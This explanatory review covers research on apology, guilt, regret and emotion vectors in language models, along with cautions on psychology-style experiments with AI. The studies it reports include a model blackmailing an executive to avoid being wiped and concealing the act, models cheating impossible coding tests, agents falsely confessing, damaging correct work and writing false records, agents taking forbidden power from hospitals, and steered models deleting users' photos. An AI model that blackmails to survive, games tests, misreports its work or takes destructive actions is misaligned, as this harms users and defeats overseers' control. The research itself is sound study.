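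The prompt described a round that had supposedly just ended in one of four ways: both players cooperated, both defected, only the model defected, or only its partner did. The model decided whether to apologise and, if so, wrote a message of up to 30 words. It also picked a reason for its decision from a list that included remorse, repairing trust, future benefit and politeness. The partner did the same. Each player then read the other's message and reason and chose A or B again.

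The study produced 8,640 records. In 480, the prompt described only the round that had just ended. In another 7,680, it also described an earlier round, including who had apologised afterwards. In the last 480, the model could compensate its partner by taking over some of the partner's penalty points. For example, if the model had betrayed its partner and had 0 points to the partner's 10, taking over 5 would make them equal.

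### Apologies without payment

The table shows what happened after rounds in which the model had supposedly betrayed a cooperating partner and could offer only words. The first row covers trials without an earlier round, and the other two rows cover trials with and without one.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apologised | about 17 of 30 (estimate) | Nearly always | Nearly always | 30 of 30 |
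| Cooperated after apologising | 73% | 96% | 99% | 48% |
| Partner cooperated after the apology | 76% | 66% | 46% | 21% |

The estimate for Claude combines two reported figures. Claude apologised in six of the 30 trials in which its partner had betrayed it, and its apology rate was 36.67 percentage points higher when it had betrayed its partner. This is hard to reconcile with a sentence in the paper suggesting that Claude apologised most after rounds in which it had cooperated.

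If an apology expresses guilt, a model should apologise when it was at fault and not when its partner was. GPT-5.5 and Gemini came close to this. In the trials with an earlier round, their apology rates were 95 and 97 percentage points higher when they had betrayed their partner than when their partner had betrayed them. Mistral apologised every time its partner had betrayed it. A person might apologise in that position to restore cooperation, but Mistral then cooperated only about 20% of the time.

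Claude's apologies helped to predict its next move. After betraying its partner, it cooperated in 73% of the trials in which it apologised and 41% of those in which it didn't. Mistral showed the reverse after mutual defection, cooperating in 49% of trials with an apology and 94% of those without one. GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologised after defecting, which left too few trials without an apology for comparison.

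Claude's apologies also depended on who had apologised before. After its own betrayal, it apologised in about 70% of trials if both players had apologised in the earlier round, but in only 23% if Claude alone had. This resembles a result that Science News describes from a simulation of 900 very simple programs, which were not language models. A strategy that often spread was to give up points after defecting, but only if the partner also gave up points for defecting. This condition protected the programs from exploitation. Unlike these programs, Claude gave up nothing when it apologised.

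The reasons the models gave did not reliably predict whether both players would cooperate next. When Claude had betrayed its partner and chose "repair trust" as its reason, both players cooperated next in about 74% of trials, compared with about 23% when Mistral chose the same reason.

### One betrayal in detail

In one trial, Claude read that it had defected while its partner cooperated. It apologised, gave "repair trust" as its reason, and proposed that both players choose Option B from then on. Claude then chose A while its partner chose B, so the apology appears to have been only words. If the new round had counted, Claude would again have received no penalty and its partner another 10 points.

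But the partner's message had proposed that both choose Option A. Each player read the other's proposal and then picked the option the other had asked for. Claude may have been trying to go along with its partner rather than exploit it.

Other messages suggest that Claude sometimes confused the two options. In the trials with compensation, it apologised 13 times after rounds in which it had cooperated, and both players then defected every time. In one of these messages it suggested "cooperating with mutual OptionA", although Option A always meant defecting. A model that misreads the penalties can defect while trying to cooperate. Researchers could first ask the model which pair of choices gives the lowest total penalty, and exclude the trials in which it answers incorrectly.

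### When the models could pay

When the models could also offer compensation after their own betrayal, all four apologised in all 30 of their trials. Without that option, Claude had apologised in only about 17 of 30. The table groups each model's 30 trials by whether the model paid compensation and what it did next.

| After betraying its partner and apologising | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mistral Large 3 |
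|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid, then cooperated | 5 | 29 | 8 | 18 |
| Paid, then defected | 9 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Did not pay, then cooperated | At least 9 | 0 or 1 | 22 | 0 |
| Did not pay, then defected | At most 7 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |

Payment followed by cooperation is the clearest case of repair, because the model makes up for some of the earlier harm and does not repeat it. A model that cooperates without paying has changed its behaviour but leaves its partner with the 10 points. One that pays and then defects again makes up for some of the earlier harm but risks causing more. If it does neither, it has apologised without compensating its partner or changing its behaviour.

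By this standard, GPT-5.5 repaired the harm in 29 of 30 trials, while Gemini usually changed its behaviour without paying. Claude cooperated less often after paying (5 of 14 trials) than after only apologising (at least 9 of 16), though both samples are small. Mistral paid every time but defected again in 12 of 30 trials.

The models that made more payments did not make larger ones. Gemini's eight payments averaged 5 points, compared with 4.4 for GPT-5.5, 3.7 for Claude and 3.5 for Mistral. No model paid after a round in which it had cooperated. Only Mistral paid after mutual defection, and those payments averaged 2 points. Its partner was a copy in the same position, so the two payments probably often cancelled out.

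Gemini's partner cooperated in all eight trials in which Gemini paid, but in only four of the 22 in which it didn't. This resembles the finding that people find costly apologies more convincing. But Gemini chose when to pay, and its messages may have differed in other ways when it did. Mistral's partner cooperated in only one of 30 trials, even though Mistral paid in all of them. The payments also involved no real loss, because the experiment ended with the next choice and nothing depended on the points.

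### Nobody chose the betrayal

The study's main weakness is that the prompt included the statement "You chose Option A" instead of letting the models choose whether to betray their partner. The results therefore show what a model does when it reads that it has betrayed its partner.

This matters most for GPT-5.5, which looks like the most remorseful of the four. In the trials with compensation, it cooperated in 58 of the 60 cases in which its partner had betrayed it, so its cooperation after supposedly betraying a partner may be what it does anyway. It may also rarely betray anyone in an actual game. Gemini's behaviour depended more on who had betrayed whom. It cooperated in all 30 trials in which it had betrayed its partner, but in only 21 of the 60 in which its partner had betrayed it. This difference could reflect guilt-like behaviour or a simple rule of punishing defectors.

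Researchers could let the model make the first choice and assign the partner's move at random. A model that defects would then either betray a cooperating partner or meet another defector. If it apologised and paid more after betraying a cooperator, the difference would come from the harm its own choice had caused.

Ufeoshi and colleagues tested no people. The human experiments with similar games tested whether apologies and penance restore cooperation, not how often people volunteer them after defecting, so these experiments provide no human rate to compare with GPT-5.5's 29 payments in 30 trials.

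### Confessing to mistakes that never happened

An apology is evidence that a model has recognised its fault only if the model apologises less when it has done nothing wrong. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14 models working as agents on 365 tasks. In each task, the agent either finished work correctly or took over correct work with a record of why it was right. It then received a false claim that the work had caused a problem. The agent couldn't reach the outside systems that held the facts to disprove the claim, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

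The researchers measured damage by running a fixed set of later events, such as 60 attempts to connect to a website, on whatever the agent left behind. Another model judged whether the agent had fully or partly accepted the blame, which an agent can do without apologizing. Its judgments matched those of human experts in 85% of the 60 runs the experts checked.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol damaged correct work in 48.20% of its runs. In 35.18% of all its runs, it accepted at least part of the blame and damaged the work without basing the change on the evidence. In one task, someone from the finance team pasted in a line that seemed to show the exchange rate falling from 0.92 to 0.88. The project's records listed 0.92 as the approved rate, but GPT-5.6-Sol had a helper agent change it, which mispriced every item sold in euros.

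Some agents also wrote their false confessions into the project's records. In one case, a teammate claimed that a correct fix broke a supplier's contract, though the workspace contained no such clause. Qwen-3.5-Flash replaced the fix and recorded that the original had "violated Cobalt's contract addendum". A later reader would take that record for an honest admission.

A short calculation shows how much these false confessions weaken real ones. Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that an agent did or did not cause a fault, and that a guilty agent always accepts the blame. GPT-5.6-Sol accepted at least part of the blame in 41% of runs in which it was innocent. If it confesses, the probability that it caused the fault is

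1 / (1 + 0.41) ≈ 71%,

which is not much better than the 50% the user started with. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted the blame in only 3.5% of runs, so its confession would raise the probability to about 97%. These figures are generous to the models, because Mao and colleagues tested only false accusations and a guilty agent might not always confess.

The accusation itself seems to produce many of the confessions. The researchers scored acceptance of blame from 0 to 100. The average across all models was 39 when someone directly blamed the agent, but only 10 when the doubt came solely from the agent's own earlier notes. This supports the suspicion that coding agents' long confessions were in large part a response to the angry users who questioned them.

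The results also go against what self-justification would predict. The ten models that did best overall accepted more blame for work they had just completed than for earlier work with saved evidence. For example, Claude Opus 5 accepted blame in 12.0% of runs on new work and 5.2% on earlier work. The four weakest models accepted more blame for the earlier work. The two kinds of work involved different tasks, so this isn't a clean comparison, but the results of the top ten fit Kumaran and colleagues' finding that models give too much weight to disagreement.

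An agent's actions after confessing are also unreliable evidence of fault. GPT-5.6-Sol often confessed and then tried to put things right, as guilt would lead a person to do, but nothing was wrong and the attempted repair caused the harm. When researchers told GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3 not to undo finished work without new evidence they could check, the share of runs in which they accepted blame fell from 39% to 17%, and the share with damage fell from 42% to 13%.

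No people did these tasks. An employee whose manager blames a correct change for an outage might well undo the change too, especially without access to the outside system. But people can lose trust or a job by admitting a fault, as the candidate accused over her tax return could, so they have a reason to check the accusation first, which an agent lacks unless its training or instructions provide one.

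### Telling a model that it feels guilty

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) tried to get agents to repair harm by giving them an artificial sense of guilt. Four copies of a model had to keep enough power to survive for 13 turns. They could share a small battery or take power from a forbidden grid that supplied hospitals and homes. Taking power from the grid was the model's own choice, unlike the betrayals in the apology game.

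The researchers gave the guilt signal to two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5 72B, both old by late 2026. Whenever an agent used the grid, a number representing guilt rose by 10 and then fell by 1 each turn. While the number was high, the agent's prompt included a first-person statement that it felt very guilty and had "an impulse to rectify my mistake." The researchers used a similar signal to tell agents that they felt satisfied after sharing power or spending time together.

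When power was scarce, the two signals together reduced Gemini's use of the grid from 36 times per game to about 8, and Qwen's from 31 to 7. Some agents apologised, invited the others to talk or offered them power. One tried to give power away to make up for what it had done, but couldn't because it was in the wrong room. Transfers were rare, averaging 2.3 per game for Gemini and 0.6 for Qwen, but neither model made any without the signals.

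Mohammadi and Yavari say the agents discovered this repair without explicit instruction. But the prompt told the agents they had an impulse to rectify their mistake, which comes close to telling them to make amends. An experiment can't test whether models react to harm with guilt if its prompt gives them the guilt and the impulse to repair.

In another version of the experiment, the researchers told agents from the start that they would feel guilty after using the grid and satisfied after sharing. Some agents treated guilt as a rule of the game and planned to take the power first and make up for it later, which the researchers call "sin now, atone later". One Gemini agent decided to use the grid and then give power to another agent to "alleviate my guilt". Both models transferred power more often with this advance warning than with the signals, but Qwen used the grid about 21 times per game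 instead of 7.

The agents also offered amends to one another rather than to the hospitals and homes whose power they had taken. They could give power only to other agents and could not return it to the grid, so the only way to help the people they had harmed was to stop taking it. A better test would let agents return the power and would tell them only what had happened to the hospitals, without mentioning guilt or an urge to put things right.

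## Representations of regret and distress inside the model

Mohammadi and Yavari gave their agents guilt by writing it into the prompt. Researchers who can see and change a model's internal activity can instead look for a pattern that represents guilt or distress, then add it without changing the prompt. This tests whether the pattern affects what the model does, which a model's apology can't show. The clearest results so far concern desperation and pain. There is much less evidence about guilt or regret after a harmful choice.

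### How researchers find a pattern and test it

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, a long list of numbers represents the token and what the model has computed about its context. To find the pattern for a concept, researchers record these numbers while the model reads many texts that involve the concept, average them, and subtract the average for other texts. The result is a list of numbers called a vector.

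Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but suppose this one had only two, which averaged (5, 2) in stories about guilt and (3, 2) in stories about other emotions. The guilt vector would be the difference between these averages, (2, 0).

Researchers can then measure how closely the model's activity on a new text matches the vector. A close match shows that the pattern is present, but it may accompany a behaviour without influencing it. Steering, which the slot-machine study used to raise and lower bets, tests for influence by adding the vector while the model runs:

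new activity = old activity + strength × vector

If the model behaves differently when researchers add the pattern, the pattern can affect its behaviour. But almost any disturbance might do that, so careful researchers also add random vectors of the same size for comparison.

### Desperation and calm in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for 171 emotion words from Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model. The words include "guilty", "regretful", "remorseful" and "ashamed". For each word, Claude wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion, without using the word or its direct synonyms. In one story about guilt, a man has secretly pawned his grandmother's engagement ring.

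The researchers ran the stories back through the model, averaged its activity for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral conversations. The resulting vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, when a user reported taking Tylenol, the "afraid" vector became more active as the stated dose rose to a dangerous level, though nothing else in the prompt changed.

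The researchers then steered the model in two tests of misconduct. In the first, it played Alex, an email assistant that learns from company emails that it will be wiped within minutes and that the executive in charge is having an affair, which gives it a way to blackmail him. In the second, the model had to write code that could add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time limit. The numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced, so the model could cheat by using a formula that gives wrong totals for many other lists.

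| Steering at strength 0.05 | Blackmailed the executive | Cheated on the adding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

A strength of 0.05 means the added vector was about 5% as large as the model's typical activity at that layer. Across seven impossible coding tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers strongly suppressed the "desperate" vector and about 70% of the time when they strongly added it.

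The blackmail test used an early version of the model. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the released version rarely blackmails anyone. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect isn't simply one of negative emotion.

When the researchers steered the model towards "desperate" in the adding task, it cheated more, but its reasoning showed no clear sign of emotion. A calm explanation is therefore weak evidence that no such internal pattern influenced a choice. The same limit applies to the nuclear crisis games, where Payne was struck by the models' calm but had only their text as evidence.

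### Guilt in the same study

Sofroniew and colleagues' experiments on misconduct mostly concern the pressure that leads up to it. In one coding transcript, the model's representation of "desperate" became more active as its attempts failed, and less active once its cheat passed the tests. A person might feel relief at that point and guilt later. These readings track only desperation, so they can't show whether anything like guilt followed in the model.

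One steered transcript, in which "calm" was suppressed, continues after the blackmail. The model sent the threat, wrote "But I HAD TO", and planned to send some ordinary emails to appear to be doing its normal job. We would call this self-justification and concealment in a person. But this is a single transcript from a model in an artificially induced panic, and withdrawing the threat would have defeated its purpose.

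The researchers also steered the model with the "guilty" vector itself in simple tests. When asked how an unnamed man felt, the model replied that he felt "ashamed and guilty", but when asked how it felt, it wrote that it was attentive and ready to help, though uncertain about the depth of its feelings. A similar guilt vector, built from dialogues, had a stronger effect. When the user wrote only "Hi, Claude", the model gave a garbled confession about disclosing information on its training and said it should have told the user earlier.

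Nothing had happened in that conversation for the model to confess to, so the added pattern alone could produce a confession. False accusations also produced confessions in Mao and colleagues' study.

Another result may help explain why coding agents apologised at such length to angry users. The researchers built separate vectors for the emotions of the current speaker and of the other person in a conversation. The vector for the other person's anger was closest to the vectors for the current speaker's "sorry" (0.36) and "guilty" (0.34), on a scale where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. Steering the model with this anger vector made it apologise to a user who had only said hello.

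Those similarities are modest, however. They may also partly reflect how Claude writes scenes with an angry person, because Claude wrote the dialogues used to derive the vectors.

It may also be hard to tell guilt apart from general misery. When the researchers sorted the 171 vectors into ten groups, "guilty", "regretful" and "remorseful" fell into a group of 32 that also contained "lonely", "jealous" and "desperate". An increase in the "guilty" reading would be stronger evidence of guilt if the readings for these other emotions did not increase as well.

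### Regret as admitting an error

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Compositional Architecture of Regret in Large Language Models*, looked for regret directly but defined it narrowly, as a model explicitly expressing regret after seeing evidence against a false answer it gave earlier. They tested three sizes of LLaMA-2, an old open model from Meta.

The researchers started with 1,356 questions and used fake evidence to lead the model to a false answer. They then gave it a vague hint and asked, "Do you regret your previous answer?" Finally, they showed it the true evidence and asked which previous answer it regretted. Most of the final replies expressed regret, which is to be expected because the question assumed it.

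The researchers recorded the model's activity at the word "regret" in these replies and at equivalent positions in the original false answers. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to tell the two apart. With activity from the model's last layer, the probe was right at least 97% of the time for all three model sizes.

This result is weaker than it seems because every positive example came from the word "regret". The probe might have learned to detect the word, or the kind of sentence that contains it. A better test would include admissions of error that don't use the word and sentences in which the model describes someone else's regret.

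Cui and colleagues also divided the neurons, the individual numbers in the layer's list, into three groups. "Regret" neurons were relatively more active in the regret examples, "non-regret" neurons were relatively less active in them, and "dual" neurons fell in between. The researchers then switched groups off by setting their values to −1, and measured the combined effect of two groups as:

accuracy with both groups off / average accuracy with each group off alone

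In the largest model, the probe was 99.6% accurate with either the regret neurons or the dual neurons switched off, but only 49.3% accurate with both off. The ratio of the second accuracy to the first is about 0.49, where 1 would mean that switching off both groups did no more damage than switching off one. The researchers concluded that regret depends on groups of neurons working together.

Switching off both groups, which make up 7,889 of the layer's 8,192 neurons, lowered the probe's accuracy to 49.3%. The number of neurons alone doesn't explain the drop, because accuracy was still 99.7% when the researchers switched off as many neurons at random. But with both groups off, the probe classified every example as not regret, so its accuracy was just the share of examples that weren't regret. In the middle-sized model, accuracy with both groups off was still 90.3%.

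More importantly, these changes affected only the probe's input. The researchers did not have the model write new replies with the neurons switched off, so we don't know whether it would have expressed less regret.

The study also tested something fairly different from regret over a harmful choice. The model produced the false answer itself, but fake evidence had misled it, and the answer hurt nobody. The model only had to recognise that an answer was wrong, not compare its result with what another choice would have led to. A closer test would record an agent's internal activity when it first reads that a folder it deleted held the only copy of someone's records, before anyone mentions regret.

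### Steering a model towards pain

*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) tested whether a pattern for distress inside a model makes it more likely to choose harm. The paper defines pain broadly to include grief, humiliation and repeated failure. To find the pattern, called a pain vector, the researchers compared sentences about five kinds of pain with five kinds of control sentence, such as descriptions of threats or unpleasant events without pain. They found a pain vector in all 25 open models they examined.

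This vector is somewhat related to guilt. One of the five kinds of pain is moral injury, which means being forced to act against one's values, and the vector makes words such as "guilt", "shame" and "worthless" more likely. The researchers also added it while models completed neutral prompts, such as one about putting receipts in a drawer. As they increased the vector's strength, the models went from expressing vague discomfort to calling themselves failures and bad people, even though they had done nothing wrong.

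The behavioural experiments used Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba. The researchers first trained it to stop replying that an AI feels no pain, so its behaviour may differ from that of the public version. The model then had to choose between two buttons. In the main comparison, one button permanently deleted the user's poems and photos of their children, and the other did nothing.

The table shows how often the 32-billion-parameter version chose the first option in each pair.

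| Choice | No steering | Random vector | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete the user's photos, or delete their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
| Delete its own weights, or do nothing | 5% | 21% | 9% | 58% | 75% |
| Send a false answer, or an accurate one | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

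General impairment doesn't explain the effect of steering, since the model answered 138 of 200 factual questions correctly with the pain vector and 137 without it. An unlucky choice of random vectors doesn't explain it either. The researchers tried 100 more on four of the destructive choices, and no more than five matched the pain vector on any one choice. In the larger 72-billion-parameter version, however, the sadness vector led the model to delete the photos instead of doing nothing about as often as the pain vector did (54% against 51%).

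The researchers asked the model which button would be better to press and, separately, which would be worse. Without steering, it always called the harmless button better and the harmful one worse. When steered with the pain vector, it named the harmful button in reply to both questions on 52% of prompts, and it never called the harmful button better and the harmless one worse. The vector seems to have drawn the model towards the harmful button whatever the question was, so the steered model did not clearly prefer to do harm.

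The model was not trying to escape the pain either. When one button offered relief and the other did nothing, it chose relief 56% of the time with the pain vector and 86% of the time without it. When the button that deleted the photos also offered relief, the steered model chose that button 55% of the time, down from 75% without the offer.

The results also depend heavily on the steering strength. At half the strength, most choices stayed close to those of the unsteered model. At one and a half times the strength, they depended on which button came first.

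### Distress before harm and guilt after it

Human guilt follows harm and prompts repair, but in this experiment the researchers imposed the distress before the harmful choice. The 75% figure therefore doesn't measure how the model would react to having deleted someone's photos.

Some trials continued after a harmful choice. In these, the harmful button was also described as bringing relief, and the model's only feedback was the word "Done". The two larger Qwen models pressed the same button again in 88% to 97% of trials when the steering stayed on, and in 24% to 72% when the first press turned it off. Without steering, they had chosen these buttons at most 4% of the time on their first choice.

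The repeated presses may have causes other than a lack of remorse. They might resemble the habit of sticking to a visible earlier answer, which Kumaran and colleagues found in other models. The steering may also have had a lasting effect, because the researchers retained the model's activity from the steered part of the conversation. The model also had little chance to show guilt, because the buttons offered no way to restore the files or warn the user, and "Done" contained no information about any harm.

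Tagliabue and colleagues also gave the model the same choice without steering, after 140 conversations in which a user insulted, dismissed or manipulated it. The pain pattern was active in such conversations, but the model never chose to delete the photos in the 560 times it was given the choice. Steering with a pattern can therefore have effects that the pattern does not have when it arises from a conversation, perhaps because it is weaker there. Similarly, if adding a guilt vector made an agent restore lost files, that would not show that guilt-like activity had caused any repair the agent made without steering.

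### Whose guilt would the pattern represent?

Suppose an agent deletes a folder, the user complains, and the "guilty" vector becomes active. The model may be representing its own situation, or it may just be processing a text in which somebody ought to feel guilty.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same vectors respond to the emotions of the user, the AI assistant and fictional characters. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector became active when the model read the executive's plea to a colleague to keep his affair secret. The "guilty" vector was active while the model wrote a monologue for a fictional AI that had begun to pursue its own survival, so any wrongdoing in that case was the character's rather than the model's.

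The pain vector was more selective. In 420 conversations, Tagliabue and colleagues found that it averaged +0.43 standard deviations from the mean when a user mistreated the model and −0.60 when the user was suffering. To check that the wording alone did not explain this, they rewrote three kinds of abuse so that users directed it at themselves, for example by changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". The averages for the three kinds fell from between +0.25 and +0.70 to between −0.15 and +0.19. The researchers still could not tell whether the pattern represents the model itself, the assistant character it plays, or whoever is about to speak.

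These conversations also concern harm done to the model, whereas guilt is about harm the model has done. The closest case to guilt is a user accusing the model of a moral failure. Such accusations raised the readings for pain, fear and negative emotion together, but the model may not have done what it was accused of.

Changing the target could also work for guilt. Researchers could show an agent a log that records a deletion under either its own name or another agent's, then measure how active the "guilty" vector is before the agent replies. Higher activation when the log has the agent's own name would suggest that the pattern depends on responsibility as well as on the subject of the text.

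Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, so activity in them would not show a lasting state like the guilt a person can feel for days after hurting someone. They also trained a probe to detect emotions that a character has but does not express. It worked fairly well on dialogues like those in its training data, but in ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content.

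A lasting state might still exist in a form these methods miss. The model may not need one, though, because it can use earlier text to produce the pattern again when it becomes relevant. An agent could therefore return to a mistake hours later and try to repair it without having been in a guilt-like state in between.

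## Whether the model recognises the experiment

Most of the experiments described so far adapt published studies of people, and the models' training data probably included descriptions of those studies. A model that behaves as people did may therefore be repeating a result it has learned. Training could also make a model behave more sensibly than people, because textbooks that describe the sunk-cost effect usually also advise readers to ignore money they can't get back.

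A model can also do well on a familiar kind of test but fail when a detail changes. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) describes a test of whether GPT-4, an old model, could work out that a character held a false belief. In one version, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when the story put an object on a box instead of in it.

### Five experiments in familiar and new settings

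Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tried to separate remembered results from general tendencies by giving models two versions of five classic experiments. The familiar version was the textbook task, and the new version had the same structure but invented content, such as matching strings of symbols instead of the lengths of lines.

The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task. It also either gave the model no persona or included a sentence describing it as warm and cooperative or as sceptical and comfortable disagreeing with others. Each experiment had 12 conditions. Three open models took the conformity test, but only OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took the other four tests.

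Four of the experiments measured the following:

- Conformity is how often the model gives an obviously wrong answer after scripted companions have all given it.
- Anchoring is how far a number in the question pulls the model's estimate, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as far as the number moves).
- Framing is how much more often the model picks a safe option when the prompt describes the results as gains than when it describes them as losses.
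- Sunk cost is how much more often the model continues a project when the prompt mentions an earlier investment.

The table shows the results for gpt-oss-120B without a persona. The human figures are rough summaries of earlier research.

| Effect | People | Familiar, not named | Familiar, named | New, not named | New, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 37% | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% |
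| Anchoring | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Framing (percentage points) | 50 | 2.0 | 61.9 | 1.9 | 78.7 |
| Sunk cost (percentage points) | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model conformed only when the prompt named the experiment. In these answers it stated the correct line and then went along with the group, so it hadn't misjudged the lines. Naming the experiment made almost no difference to the two Llama models. When Llama 3.3 70B also had the agreeable persona, it conformed in 46.2% of trials with lines but only 3.8% with symbols, which looks like memory of one particular experiment. But the symbols were also harder for the Llama models, so the two tasks may not be equally good tests.

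Anchoring did not depend on the name. The model ignored the number when it knew the answer, and more or less repeated it when asked about an invented quantity. That may be reasonable, since the prompt contained no other information about the quantity. People are partly swayed by the number even when they know something about the subject.

Framing mattered only when the prompt named the experiment, and the effect was then larger in the new setting than in the familiar one. If the model had only been recalling the famous figures, the effect should have been larger in the familiar setting. The model may instead have learned the general lesson that people in framing experiments respond differently to gains and losses. But Bose used only one story for each setting, so the difference could also come from the stories. With the sceptical persona, the effect in the versions that named the experiment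 reversed, to −31.9 points in the familiar setting and −45.6 in the new one.

In the fifth experiment, the model was asked to divide points between its own group and another that differed only in something trivial, such as preferring the painter Klee to Kandinsky. In the familiar, named version, it refused in 23.8% of trials without a persona and about 2% with either persona. When it did take part in the named versions, it favoured its own group by 8% to 25% of the points, compared with about 35% in people.

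The effect of naming the experiment is hard to interpret, because a prompt that mentions a "conformity experiment" may lead the model to recognise the study or may simply hint that it should conform. Bose suggests testing this with a wrong name, for example by telling the model that the conformity task is a study of anchoring, but has not yet done so.

### The missing sunk-cost effect

Sunk cost had no effect in nine of the 12 conditions. In the other three, all with the sceptical persona, the difference was at most 1.9 percentage points, or three answers out of 160. In two of these, the model was slightly less likely to continue when the prompt mentioned an earlier investment.

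Barkett and colleagues began their investment study from the idea that models may inherit human biases from the writing they learn from. The sunk-cost result counts against a simple version of that idea. The training data of gpt-oss-120B must have included many accounts of people putting more money into failing investments, but human writing also contains a great deal of advice against doing so.

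The new settings can't show whether the model learned from that advice, because a model can apply a general rule such as "Ignore what you have already spent" to an invented project as easily as to a famous one. The model may therefore lack the bias or have learned to correct for it. Bose suggests that models may have no equivalent of the pride or anticipated regret that contribute to the bias in people, but adds that this kind of experiment can't establish that.

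The prompts also made the right answer rather obvious by stating that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it was more cost-effective. If the model would have abandoned nearly every such project anyway, mentioning an earlier investment could have had little effect on its answer. Bose didn't test people on the same prompts, so we don't know whether they would have shown the usual 35-point effect.

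The earlier investment was only a sentence in the prompt, and the model hadn't chosen the project, so the experiment tests sunk cost rather than escalation of commitment.

We also can't generalise from a test of one model, as the Llama models' different results on conformity show. Bose cites a study by Pagliaro in which eight models showed weak or negligible sunk-cost effects, but Malberg and colleagues found signs of escalation in at least some of the 20 older models they tested. Even gpt-oss-120B might behave differently if the project's prospects were uncertain.

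### Can a model match people without recognising the study?

If models mainly repeat remembered results, they should match human results best on the experiments they can identify. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) checked this in *HumanStudy-Bench*, which compares ten models with people on 12 classic studies. They scored each match from 0 to 1, where 1 means the model's data and the human data clearly agree about whether an effect exists. After some of the tasks, they asked the model whether it recognised the source.

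One of these studies found that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is harmful than when it is helpful. DeepSeek V3.2 identified the study in every run and gpt-oss-120B in only 5% of runs, yet both scored above 0.99. In the Trust Game, one player sends money to another, who decides how much to return. DeepSeek V3.2 identified this game in 95% of runs and gpt-oss-120B in 65%, but they scored only 0.29 and 0.35, respectively.

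So recognising a study was neither necessary nor sufficient for behaving like the people in it. But the check covered only two models and two studies, and a model that can't name a study may still have learned its result. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues reworded the materials or removed the names of people and places, which lowered the scores by at most 0.052. Bose's new settings changed the content of the tasks much more than these edits did.

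The two sets of results are compatible. A model can know a famous result without reproducing it, and naming the experiment may prompt it to reproduce that result, so researchers should at least leave the name out of the prompt. But neither study included a task in which a model's own choice had harmed someone, so we don't know how much recognising the experiment affects how models react to harm they have caused.

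### Three different questions

Lin distinguishes between studying how a model behaves and using it to simulate people. An experimenter who wants a simulation may in turn be asking what people in general would do or what one particular character would do. These questions can sound much alike, but the same model may answer them differently. Here is a sample prompt for each, based on the investment task:

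- **What the model does:** "You chose Project A, and it has lost money. How much of the next $20 million will you put into it?"
- **What it thinks a person would do:** "A manager chose Project A, and it has lost money. How much of the next $20 million would a typical manager put into it?"
- **What a persona would do:** "You are Ruth. You have championed Project A for 20 years and your savings depend on it. It has lost money. How much of the next $20 million will you put into it?"

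o4-mini might answer the first prompt with about $5 million, since it gave $4.65 million to its own failed choice in Barkett and colleagues' study. A model that remembers Staw's students might answer the second with $13 million. For the third, o4-mini might say about $14 million, because it gave 69% of the money to the failing division when it played a troubled executive. Only the first answer would show how the model reacts to its own choice, and only if it really had chosen Project A earlier in the conversation.

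Another of Bose's experiments shows that the first two questions can have different answers. In each run, a model gave a preference and then an estimate of the percentage of others who would share it. The preferences were mostly the same across runs, but the estimates were only modest majorities, which would be more realistic for people. The estimates were too low by 3.8 to 18.5 percentage points on average, whereas people usually overestimate how many others agree with them.

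A persona can also hide the effect researchers want to measure. In an experiment on returning favours, a scripted character asked the model for something burdensome, in some cases after doing it a favour. The model always agreed when given an agreeable persona and almost never did when given a sceptical one, whether or not the character had done it a favour first.

Adding more detail to a persona doesn't reliably make a model respond more like people. Liu and colleagues found that adding a participant's age, gender and occupation improved the match with human results for nine of the ten models, but by only 0.033 on average. Adding a life story improved the match for some models and worsened it for others, with no overall gain.

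### Hundreds of runs are not hundreds of people

Bose excluded the experiment on shared preferences from the main results because repeated runs of one model are not a population. Running the same prompt 500 times gives 500 samples from one model, whereas a survey of 500 people gives answers from people with different histories. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that counting such runs as separate participants makes the sample look larger, and the results more certain, than they are.

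A model's answers also vary less from run to run than people's answers vary from person to person. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) tested this with 14 studies from Many Labs 2 and found that the amount of variation depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Low temperatures inflated the effect sizes because the answers hardly varied, while high temperatures made more of the answers unusable.

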